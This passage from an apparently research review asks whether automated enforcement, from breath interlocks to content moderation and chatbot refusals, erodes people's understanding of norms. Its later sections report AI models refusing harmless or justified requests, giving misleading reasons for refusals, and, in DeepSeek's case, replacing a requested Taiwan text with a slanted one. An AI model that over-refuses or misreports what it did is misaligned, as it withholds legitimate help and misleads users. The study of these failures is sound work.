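Addiction probably explains much of the interlock results. As Rauch and colleagues point out, many repeat drunk drivers are dependent on alcohol. They may be able to explain exactly why drunk driving is wrong and still do it. Hardly anyone has a comparable compulsion to ask a chatbot for a former colleague's address, so the interlock is a poor model for refusals. The lack of erosion is also only limited reassurance, because people with three or more drunk-driving offences already comply so little. The typical chatbot user starts out with a fair amount of respect for other people's privacy, so a guardrail could weaken it more.

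Habit is a better explanation for the speed trials. A driver who has gone slightly over the limit for twenty years won't necessarily lose the habit in four months. The conditioning that Rauch and colleagues propose is also a kind of habit, and it took two years of breath tests to form, if it formed at all. Most people meet AI refusals far too rarely to form such a habit. Someone who asks a chatbot for something forbidden once a month gets much less repetition than a driver with an interlock, who has to take a breath test every time they start the car. But the personnel officer who sends every request for staff details through an assistant could get into the habit of relying on it quite quickly.

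McDonald's explanation, limited attention, carries over to AI most easily. A programmer who builds a staff directory may know that home addresses don't belong in it, but stop checking for them because the model behind it always catches them. If the company then switches to a model without that guardrail, addresses will get through. In a removal test this would look like lost understanding, even though the programmer might still be able to explain very well why addresses are private. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to ask the programmer to judge new cases, such as whether the directory may show staff birthdays or who is on sick leave. The researchers in these trials counted arrests, measured speeds and checked what doctors ordered, and they also asked the British drivers about their beliefs. None of them asked participants what the norm required in an unfamiliar case.

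## Studies of automated enforcement on online platforms and in sport

The road trials followed a few thousand drivers at most. Social media companies enforce rules on millions of people and record what those people do next, so researchers can detect much smaller effects. The rules are also closer to the ones behind chatbot refusals, because they govern what people may write. But nearly all of the data concern people's behaviour rather than their understanding of the rules, and none of the studies below switched enforcement off for people who had grown used to it.

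### Just above and just below a threshold

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, drew on 412 million public comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break the company's rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who had not changed their settings to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the commenter.

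Researchers can use the thresholds to estimate the effect of deletion by comparing people whose comments scored just above the line with people whose comments scored just below it. Comparing everyone who lost a comment with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because people who threaten others differ from most users in many ways. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score 0.90 or more. A comment that scores 0.901 is about as bad as one that scores 0.899, and which side of the line each falls on is largely luck. If people just above the line then behave differently from people just below it, the deletion is probably the cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

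In practice the line is blurred, since users can report a comment that scored too low and other systems can spare one that scored too high. The researchers corrected for this with a division:

effect of deletion = (change in later violations at the threshold) ÷ (change in the share of comments deleted at the threshold)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the line and 70% of those just above it, and that people whose comments fall just above the line later commit 0.05 fewer violations each than people whose comments fall just below it. Being above the line raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points, so each deletion prevents an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 violations.

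Among people with no recent violations, deletion cut violations over the next week roughly in half, preventing about 0.12 per person when people just below the threshold committed 0.23 on average. It also cut comments by about a third, or 4.6 from an average of 13. Violations fell by a larger share than comments, so people weren't breaking fewer rules just because they were writing less. Over four weeks, the drop in violations was still statistically significant, but the drop in comments no longer was.

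Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its writer did later. Only deletion came with a warning, so people may well have to know about enforcement to learn from it. But Facebook also hid comments at lower scores than it deleted them, so the two estimates concern different comments, and the warning may not explain the difference. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold.

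The drop in violations doesn't show that anyone understood the rule better. People may have thought about why threats are wrong, or they may have feared the one-day suspension Facebook imposed on people with a recent earlier violation. They may also have learned to word their threats so that the software scored them lower. The researchers counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted a comment, so a threat that got past the software would usually not have been counted.

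When Facebook deleted a comment from a discussion that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, the deletion prevented almost one later violation there. The effect was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the person whose comment was deleted. The other participants couldn't see that Facebook had deleted anything, so they couldn't have learned the rule from it. Presumably they just had one less threat to react to, so violations can fall a good deal without anybody learning anything.

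Facebook's software moderated everyone in the study, including people just below the threshold. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one more deletion on people already under automated moderation. It can't show whether years of such moderation have weakened people's understanding of the norm.

### Checking a post while someone writes it

Reddit consists of more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run under their own rules. Its Post Guidance feature checks a post against those rules while the user is still writing it. For example, r/AskReddit requires every title to end with a question mark. If a title doesn't, the user sees a message about the rule and can't submit the post until they fix it. Post Guidance is more like a chatbot refusal than Facebook's deletions are, because it acts before the violation and lets the user try again.

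*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Post Guidance with 97,616 users of 33 subreddits in the summer of 2023. When users opened the page for writing a post on a desktop computer, Reddit randomly assigned them to one of two groups of almost equal size, one with the feature and one without. The researchers followed them for 28 days.

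| Stage | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but slightly more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator, an older Reddit tool that removes posts after users submit them, removed 35% fewer of these people's posts. Other users reported their posts 9% less often and gave them more comments and upvotes. This is good for the communities and saves moderators work.

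It is less clear whether users learned much. If Post Guidance worked mainly by teaching people rules they didn't know, it should have helped newcomers most, but it helped them about as much as existing visitors. The existing visitors may never have read the rules either, or they may have known the rules but forgotten to apply them, like the doctors in McDonald's study. In the second case, Post Guidance would help only while it was on.

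Human moderators removed about as many posts from one group as from the other, which surprised the researchers enough that they looked further. When they compared only people who had submitted at least one post, moderators had removed 17.7% more from those with Post Guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think two things were happening at once:

- Some people saw that their post wasn't allowed and gave up, which reduced the number of bad posts.
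- Others saw which rule they had triggered and changed the post just enough to get past the software. AutoModerator often used similar rules, so it missed these posts too, and a human had to remove them.

If a subreddit bans a word, a user can find this out from Post Guidance and put a full stop in the middle of the word. The user has then learned how the filter works, which is the opposite of what a teacher would want. The same could happen with any refusal that reveals exactly what triggered it.

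However, the 17.7% figure is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial. Reddit assigned people to the two groups at random, but they chose whether to submit a post. If Post Guidance put off less determined users, those who remained might have been more likely to break rules anyway. Some users may also have added the missing question mark in good faith, without realising that their post broke another rule that only a human can judge. Without Post Guidance, AutoModerator would have removed such a post for its title before a moderator had to look at it.

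The question mark rule shows how a person can satisfy a filter without understanding the norm. The rule exists because r/AskReddit is for questions that other people can discuss. A user who changes "My landlord is a thief" to "My landlord is a thief?" passes the filter but still has not asked such a question.

### Removals with and without explanations

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. At the time, neither Reddit nor most subreddits automatically told users about removals, although European law now requires platforms to give reasons for most of them. Some users who were told nothing made up their own theories about how moderation worked. Users who had received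 an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

Explanations also seem to improve behaviour. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined what people did after a removal, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Those who had received explanations had fewer posts removed later, though they also posted less. However, moderators choose when to explain, and they may do so more often for people who seem sincere.

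In *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, Alsup (2026) describes a similar result from a study of about 10,000 Reddit users by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu. Users broke fewer rules and got more upvotes after having a post removed, especially if they received an explanation. Qiu attributes this partly to "a stronger understanding of community expectations". This is plausible, but the researchers measured violations and upvotes, not understanding, and users may learn what a community likes without learning why it has its rules.

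A removal often comes at the peak of an argument, so people may behave better afterwards because they have calmed down. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, accounted for this by using delays in moderation on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Human moderators there often take hours to remove a comment. Suppose they remove one person's rude comment after two hours and another's after three. During the third hour, both people have had two hours to cool off, but only the first has had a comment removed. If the first person behaves better than the second during that hour, the removal is probably the reason.

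Srinivasan and colleagues found that people on ChangeMyView whose comment had just been removed were less likely to break a rule in their next comment, both in the same discussion and in other ones. They found no evidence that the removal itself made people swear less, persuade others more often or earn more upvotes, although all three appeared to improve in a simple comparison of users' comments before and after a removal. Because of the method, the confirmed effect covers only a single comment. Moderators on ChangeMyView usually say which rule the person broke and how to appeal, so even a removal with a human explanation may change little beyond the behaviour it was aimed at.

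Moderators often explain removals publicly, which could teach many people at once. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared people who had commented in a discussion where a moderator explained a removal with similar people who hadn't. In both r/AskReddit and r/science, the bystanders became more active over the next six months, but moderators removed the same share of both groups' posts. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that bystanders may have learned the one rule in the explanation but kept breaking others.

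This is some evidence of a failure to teach, but the test was quite weak. The researchers couldn't tell who had read an explanation. They also counted removals only of posts that start a discussion, so someone who mostly wrote comments had little chance to show improvement. Shan and Qiu, by contrast, report that people seemed to learn from seeing other users' removals.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, compared bots with human moderators using 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. Users who heard from a bot were more likely to comply, and less likely to stop posting, than users who heard from a human moderator. Zhou and colleagues think an automated message feels less like a personal judgement. If they are right, chatbots could decline a request without seeming to accuse anybody.

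But Zhou and colleagues defined compliance loosely, counting people as compliant if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor kept running into moderators. More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new to post, which a person can resolve by waiting a few weeks. The bots' advantage appeared for every kind of violation, including harmful content, but moderators and bots may have dealt with different cases within each kind.

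Repeat violations also varied with the wording of the explanation and the type of violation. Messages that spelled out their reasoning were associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, where users had something definite to correct. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations when the content was harmful or illegal. Perhaps people who post such content resent a lecture, or perhaps moderators write longer messages to the worst offenders. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when people keep posting after an explanation, it is unclear whether they have accepted the norm or found a way around it.

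### Copyright filters and fair use

Copyright is a harder test of what people learn from a filter, because the norm has large exceptions that software can't easily recognise. In the United States, fair use lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances, for example to criticise it. Courts decide case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it someone has taken, and the effect on the market for it. No fixed number of seconds is always safe to copy.

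YouTube's Content ID system compares new uploads with songs and videos supplied by copyright owners. If it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track how many people watch it. A match shows that two recordings are alike, but not why somebody used the recording or whether the use hurts the owner's sales, which are questions that often decide fair use cases.

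Users can misunderstand copyright law if they treat the results of YouTube's copyright-matching software as statements of the law. The software can find a match when a critic includes 40 seconds of a film to explain how the director edited a chase, even though she may have a strong fair use argument. A user who uploads an entire album almost certainly has no such argument, but the software finds nothing if the album is by an obscure band that never gave YouTube a copy.

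YouTube lets creators clear a copyright claim by cutting out the matched section, muting it or replacing the music. After doing this a few times, a critic might come to believe that a clip is fair use if it is short enough, or that commentary doesn't count. She would have learned to predict the filter without learning the law, and might even give up a lawful use because she thought it was illegal.

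This reasoning shows what creators could easily come to believe, not that they believe it. Myths about a safe number of seconds circulated long before Content ID, so finding them among YouTubers wouldn't prove that the filter was responsible. A claim could also improve creators' understanding. Some may first hear of fair use when they look up how to dispute a claim, and a dispute requires them to say why their use is allowed.

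To test whether creators learn what the law permits or only what the filter flags, researchers could show them videos that Content ID misjudges, such as the critic's review and the obscure album. They would ask separately whether Content ID would flag each video and whether the law permits it. Creators who had learned only the filter's behavior would assume that the law prohibits whatever Content ID flags and permits everything else. To show that the filter erodes understanding of the law, researchers would also have to find that creators who deal with many claims do worse on the legal question than similar people who post where no filter checks their work.

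### A strike zone that differs from the rulebook

Fair use is vague, so it is unsurprising that software enforces something else. Baseball's strike zone looks much easier to automate because the rulebook defines it precisely. The zone is an invisible box above home plate, the slab the batter stands beside. When the batter doesn't swing at a pitch, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the box. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter; otherwise it is a ball, which counts against the pitcher.

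*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Major League Baseball took seven years to automate ball and strike calls. The league began testing its Automated Ball-Strike System in 2019 and adopted it for every regular-season game in 2026. Human umpires still call every pitch, but a team can challenge calls until it has been wrong twice, and the system's ruling on a challenge is final. The system uses a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook.

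| | Rulebook | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of the batter's standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of the batter's standing height |
| Shape | A solid box above the whole plate | A flat plane above the middle of the plate |

The machine's strike zone for a six-foot batter runs from about 19 to 39 inches above the ground however low he crouches, while the rulebook's zone would move with him.

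The league based the zone on the batter's height after it tried and failed to measure his stance reliably enough. It chose the percentages after testing how different ones affected the game, because fans wanted to see batters hit the ball more often. It made the zone flat because of curveballs, which drop sharply as they cross the plate. A curveball can clip a corner of the rulebook's box and count as a strike, but umpires usually call such a pitch a ball. When the machine enforced the full box in 2019, players complained that the zone felt "uncomfortable". The league asked umpires which pitches they would never call strikes and moved the zone to match their answers.

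Players and umpires already understood the rule differently from its written text. They had learned it from thousands of calls, including an unwritten exception for some curveballs. When the machine enforced the text exactly, its calls looked wrong to the people who knew the game best. The league changed the machine to match their understanding of the rule. A chatbot company that enforced a written privacy rule to the letter could run into the same problem, since people's working knowledge of privacy includes many exceptions that no rule mentions.

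Fans seem to have taken a different view. The league shows a ten-second animation of each challenged pitch, and one fan told Wang and colleagues that the system was "99% accurate" and showed "what's actually right". The animation compares the pitch with the machine's zone, so a viewer can watch it without learning that the rulebook describes a different zone. This is an example of people mistaking the enforced rule for the written rule, but the study rests on interviews with eleven fans and seven league executives, all before the 2026 season. Its evidence about players and umpires comes from those executives, league documents, press reports and observation.

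Wang and colleagues conclude that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". This is fairly convincing for baseball. The strike zone exists to make pitchers throw balls that a batter can reasonably hit, and several slightly different boxes would do that equally well. If everyone accepts the machine's box, it can become the rule. They extend the point to social media moderation, where it is much less convincing as a claim about norms. A person's reasons for keeping a home address private don't change when a company adjusts its filter. A user who treats the filter as the whole rule will therefore misunderstand privacy, while a baseball fan who treats the machine's box as the strike zone may not be mistaken.

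The league also tested a version in which the machine called every pitch, but in a 2024 survey only 8% of players and coaches wanted that, while 54% preferred challenges. In one of the top minor leagues that year, teams challenged about four calls a game, or roughly 1% of pitches. A player who makes a challenge has to judge the pitch and then finds out at once whether he was right, much like Sliwa's trainees with their X-rays. With full automation he would only hear the result. If moral deskilling has a counterpart in sport, players and umpires should become worse at judging pitches under full automation than under the challenge system. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but the league has used both formats and tracks where every pitch goes.

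## Audits of what AI refusals say and which rules they enforce

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually has only the text of the refusal to learn from. Researchers have collected thousands of these texts and examined the reasons they give and the rules they enforce. These audits can show what people have a chance to learn from a refusal, but not whether they learn it.

### The reasons models give

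Li and colleagues record whether the model did all, part or none of what the user asked. If it did none, they also record the reason it gave and how it phrased the refusal, such as whether it apologised or criticised the request. They applied this method to the 3,200 responses that the 16 models they tested gave to the harmful prompts. Two of the researchers coded 100 responses by hand and agreed on the reason every time. GPT-5.5 coded the full set, and its labels for the reason matched the human ones in 72 of the 77 refusals the researchers could compare.

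The models refused in 77% of cases.

| Reason in the reply | Share of refusals | Invented example, for a user who wants Dana's address |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | "Sharing someone's address without their consent would be wrong." |
| None | 23% | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to share home addresses." |
| Incapacity | 1% | "I don't have access to personal records." |

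These shares leave out the 2% of attempts that a filter blocked with an error message. Counting those as bare refusals would raise the second figure to about 25%.

Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. Two Llama 3.1 models from Meta also mostly refused without giving a reason. All three models that rarely gave reasons are fairly old, so unexplained refusals may be becoming less common. In early 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. Models now offer to help with something else in over half of all refusals, and provide some safer help in 39%.

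This weakens the argument that refusals erode understanding by giving verdicts without reasons, since most of them give a reason. However, Li and colleagues chose harmful prompts, including one that asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, and few people need an explanation of why that is wrong. Reasons matter more when a user doesn't realise that a request is a problem, such as a request for an old colleague's address, and the 70% figure may not hold for requests like that.

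### How much one sentence can explain

A reply counts as ethical in this audit if it cites harm, illegality or the unacceptability of the request. "That would be harmful" therefore counts the same as an explanation of who would get hurt and how. Li and colleagues also label a reply a "decontextualized platitude" if it states a broad moral principle without adapting it to the request.

A user who is told "Everyone deserves privacy" can't tell from that why Dana's address is more sensitive than Dana's job title. If the explanation is instead "Someone who wants to hurt Dana could wait outside the house", the user could work out that Dana's running route is sensitive too, which is the kind of inference Hills requires for understanding. So one sentence can convey why a norm holds, as it apparently did for the boys Parke told about the fragile toys, but it has to describe what could go wrong. Even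 then, it doesn't cover exceptions. The 70% includes both kinds of sentence.

An ethical reason has one advantage over a policy reason, because it answers Hart's puzzled man, who wants to know what he ought to do. As Li and colleagues distinguish them, a policy reason attributes the limit to the company, while an ethical reason presents the judgement as the model's own. This is close to Hart's distinction between reporting a rule and endorsing it. The danger is that a user given an ethical reason will hear a moral truth when the company may have added the restriction to avoid lawsuits.

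In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) studied the moral language of refusals more closely, using a linguistic method for analysing how texts express approval and disapproval. The refusals tended to open with an apology, followed by a judgement about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Zappavigna argues that they condense values into something like emblems. Users can learn from these which values the chatbot has been trained to favour, but emblems give little guidance when two values conflict. If Li and colleagues are right about apologies, refusals from newer models still contain the judgement but no longer open with an apology.

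When models refuse, they sometimes judge the user as well as the request. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 where to find child abuse material, it refused and suggested a confidential helpline for people attracted to children. Li and colleagues count the referral as an expression of concern, but argue that it treats the user as abnormal and may hurt as much as open condemnation. That seems a little harsh, since a helpline might prevent abuse. Their objection is stronger for requests about suicide and self-harm, where about 40% of refusals criticised the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Experiments with users would be needed to find out whether criticism makes people think about a norm or just resent the chatbot.

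### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Most audits assume that the rule behind a refusal is a good one. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examines what models do when it isn't. The paper defines "blind refusal" as refusing to help someone break a rule, regardless of whether the rule is defensible.

They used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to write 1,290 short requests in the voice of someone who wants to get around a rule. Some of the rules are just, and these cases serve as controls. The others have what philosophers call a defeater, a reason why the rule doesn't deserve compliance in this case:

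- The people who made the rule had no authority to make it.
- The rule itself is absurd or deeply unfair.
- The rule is reasonable, but somebody is applying it unfairly, for example to things people did before it existed.
- The rule is reasonable and fairly applied, but this user has a good excuse for breaking it.

The rules in the cases come from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords and faith groups. One automated check rejected a case if a reader couldn't tell from the text whether the defeater was real, or if the user's plan involved something like forgery that would justify a refusal anyway. A second rejected a case unless a politically moderate person would agree at once that the rule was unjust. A third marked requests that called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer system, but kept them in. Two people then reviewed 200 of the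 finished cases, and each accepted 98%.

Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families and had GPT-5.4 classify the replies without being told which model wrote them. When the rule had a defeater, models refused 75.4% of the time. Refusals include sympathetic replies that suggested a complaint or a lawyer but didn't help with the request. Dangerous knowledge explains only part of this, because models still refused 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for any. When the rule was just, they refused about 96% of the time.

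The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to whether a rule was just, but a user would have trouble learning the difference from their replies. Suppose a tenant has no idea whether a landlord's rule deserves to be followed and starts with even odds. If the study's rates applied, the chance that the rule is just after a refusal would be

95.8 ÷ (95.8 + 75.4) ≈ 56%

which is hardly better than before. Help would be much more informative, since the chance that the rule is just would then be 4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 24.6), or about 15%. But models rarely help. A tenant who treats every refusal as a verdict on the rule would conclude that nearly all rules bind, including the absurd ones.

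A more permissive model wouldn't necessarily be better at teaching people the difference between just rules and rules with a defeater. Grok-4 helped with 58% of requests to evade rules with a defeater, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade just rules. Models in the GPT-5.4 family helped with only about 8% to 11% of requests to evade rules with a defeater.

The content of the refusals is more encouraging. In 57.5% of replies about rules with a defeater, and in 56.5% of the refusals among them, the model discussed whether the user's reason undermined the rule. Pattison and colleagues see this as a failure, because the models could reason about the rule but the reasoning didn't change what they did. But for a user who wants to understand the norm, a reply like "This rule does sound unfair to families, but I won't help you hide your daughter from the landlord" may be more useful than instructions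 without comment. It separates whether a rule is just from whether to evade it, and many people think one should try to change a bad rule before breaking it. The true share of such replies is probably lower than 57.5%, since human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 counted too many replies as containing this kind of discussion.

The word "blind" is also too strong for many of the refusals. GPT-5.4 classified about 70% of the replies that didn't help as citing some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as physical danger or a risk to someone's privacy. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high. If it were right, at most 30% of the refusals could have ignored both the defeater and any separate harm.

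Pattison and colleagues also describe how refusals could erode understanding across a whole society. People have long shared advice about unfair landlords and petty workplace rules on public forums, where others can read and debate it. If they now ask a chatbot in private and it declines, the public archive stops growing. That would erode understanding even among people who never use a chatbot. Pattison and colleagues offer no data on this, and people might still go to a forum after a refusal. Tracking how many such questions the forums receive could test the idea.

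### When a model can't check the story

The researchers wrote each case so that a careful reader could tell whether the defeater was real, but a chatbot has only the user's word for it. It also has to respond in much the same way to everyone who types the same words, so its reply works more like a policy than a judgement about one person.

Suppose 100 people say they need a debtor's address to deliver court papers, and 98 are honest. Refusing delays the honest people, who can still ask the court how to proceed, while helping everyone gives two stalkers an address. Refusing is probably right, even though almost everybody is telling the truth. Now suppose 100 people want to get around a housing association's ban on drying laundry outdoors, and half have invented their excuse. If all of them get help, the only harm is that some people break the laundry rule. The case for caution depends on how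 much damage a lie could do, so it justifies many of the refusals in the study but not the general pattern of refusing in low-risk cases.

Believing users too readily is a weakness in current models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests of the models it released in September 2026, reports that Mythos 5.1 did relatively badly at resisting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

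When a model refuses out of caution, it could tell the user so. The reply "I can't tell whether you're the person you say you are, and a stalker could send me the same message" explains the refusal without suggesting that serving court papers is wrong. An honest creditor would learn that the norm has an exception and that a chatbot lacks the information to apply it. An ethical reason like "Sharing an address would violate Dana's privacy" would give that creditor a false idea of the norm.

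### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a simpler mistake, because nothing is wrong with the request. An early test, XSTest, used 250 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. A later one, OR-Bench, had 80,000 prompts. Pattison and colleagues report that safer models on OR-Bench also refused harmless requests more often, with a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. Companies have been working to weaken this correlation, and by June 2026 Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

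Over-refusal is still a serious problem in science and computer security. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ mainly in the target. In one set, the user wants a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin.

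In May 2026, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate, and since a third of the prompts were harmless, it must have refused more than four-fifths of those. At the low end, Mistral Large 3 refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with a separate group of openly harmful requests. A biologist who learned what is dangerous from Kimi would come away with almost the opposite idea from one who learned it from Mistral.

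To measure how well a model distinguishes risky prompts from harmless ones, Weidener and colleagues subtract the share of harmless prompts it refuses from the share of the riskiest prompts it refuses. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often. The score assumes that a model should refuse all the riskiest prompts, some of which were legitimate research.

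The reasons in these refusals varied far less than one might expect from Li and colleagues' results. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an ethical reason in Li and colleagues' audit. Weidener and colleagues tested it alongside three other Anthropic models and labelled 99.8% of the four models' refusals "safety policy". They think the refusals came from a few fixed templates rather than from reasoning about each request. However, they applied the label automatically when a filter blocked a response, so some refusals may have included no explanation. A model can therefore explain its refusals well on one subject and hardly at all on another, depending on whether the model or a filter refuses the request.

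Anthropic's Fable 5 showed a similar contrast at its launch in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of its tasks went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, mentions that users couldn't ask Fable about the document describing its own safety tests, though Opus handled the question well. The commentary on the September models reports fewer such false alarms. Handing a question to another model is kinder to the user than refusing it, but users who don't know why it happened learn even less about where the boundary is.

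### Rules that change without notice

Users who work out where a boundary lies may find that it has moved. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to track refusals over time. Every two weeks, it asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political topics. Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but refusal rates on some topics changed suddenly.

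Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one group of pages about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing 20% of them. This increase came from only two pages, on the history of abortion and on medical abortion, so it could have been chance. Dai and colleagues then noticed a rise in GPT-4.1 as well and tested it by repeating some requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused the history page all 100 times and a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. OpenAI had announced no change, and nobody outside the company knows whether it made one on purpose.

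A student who could use a chatbot to read about the history of abortion in August but not in September might think the subject had become improper.

The stated reasons weren't reliable either. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated a longer article more than 380 times. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. Asking a model to repeat a whole encyclopedia article is unusual, and models may give better reasons for refusing ordinary requests. Still, this is a problem for any audit that counts stated reasons, because a plausible explanation may not be what caused the refusal.

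Refusals also depend on instructions that users can't see. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four sets of background instructions. Refusal rates changed by less than 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by between 27 and 87 points for the other three. Someone who uses the same model in two apps could encounter different sets of rules.

### From flat refusals to safe completions

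OpenAI has tried to give its models options besides fully helping or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how the company trains models to judge whether their answer would be safe instead of whether the user means well. During training, a model loses reward for an unsafe answer in proportion to the harm it could do, and gains reward for helping directly or pointing the user to a safer way of reaching their goal. A model trained this way will often answer in general terms and leave out the details someone would need to cause harm.

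OpenAI compared GPT-5, which had this training, with the older o3 and found that the training made answers safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and more helpful. It also avoids much of the problem that a model can't verify users' stories. The model can give the creditor and the stalker the same answer, explaining how courts arrange for the delivery of papers but leaving out Dana's address, so it doesn't need to accuse either of lying.

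Partial compliance can hide the norm being enforced. Dai and colleagues found that models sometimes agreed to repeat a page but stopped partway, or offered a "neutral" summary without identifying what wasn't neutral about the original. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues call these strategies deceptive, which is fair for the Taiwan reply but too harsh for a summary that the model openly offers as a summary.

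A safe completion can avoid this problem by telling the user what is missing and why. The answer about court papers could explain that it leaves out the address because someone could use it to find and harass Dana. In a related approach, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal explicit and steers the rest of the reply towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. Developers can also train the statement of refusal and the reason for it separately. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports experiments that varied whether the training examples contained the statement, the reason or both, and some models learned from the reasons alone. The changes made almost no difference to the models' general abilities, so companies could probably train models to explain their refusals without making them less capable.

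## Experiments and interviews on how AI refusals and advice change people's judgement

Researchers have shown people many kinds of refusal, interviewed users whose requests chatbots had refused, and measured how much moral advice from a machine changes people's views. Most of these researchers asked about satisfaction or moral opinions, which are easier to measure than understanding.

### The refusals people like best

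Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared several ways of refusing a request, in one study about a model's technical limits and another about its social policies. People found brief denials with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated replies that diverted them to something else. However, such replies may also distract users from the rule behind the refusal.

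Zheng and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States and five styles of response. The replies in this table are invented.

| Style | Reply to a user who wants Dana's address | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | The assistant declined |
| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't share that, because someone could use it to harass Dana." | The assistant declined, and why |
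| Redirection | "I can't give out addresses, but I can help you write a message to Dana." | The assistant declined and offered something else |
| Partial compliance | "People often find old colleagues through mutual friends or networking sites." | Nothing suggests that the assistant held anything back |
| Full compliance | The address | The assistant saw no problem |

Each participant used four chatbots, which dealt with offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, one as someone with a harmless purpose and one as someone with a harmful purpose. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone who wanted to use them against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Participants rated each reply right after reading it, which produced 3,840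 sets of ratings.

Participants liked full compliance best, whichever role they were playing. Of the four kinds of refusal, they liked partial compliance best. Compared with full compliance, it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal.

The type of refusal people like best, partial compliance, therefore hides the norm. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating an "illusion of compliance". Participants even rated it higher than direct refusal on transparency, meaning how open the model was about its decision. They seem to have mistaken a friendly, vague answer for an open one, since nothing in it indicated that anything was missing.

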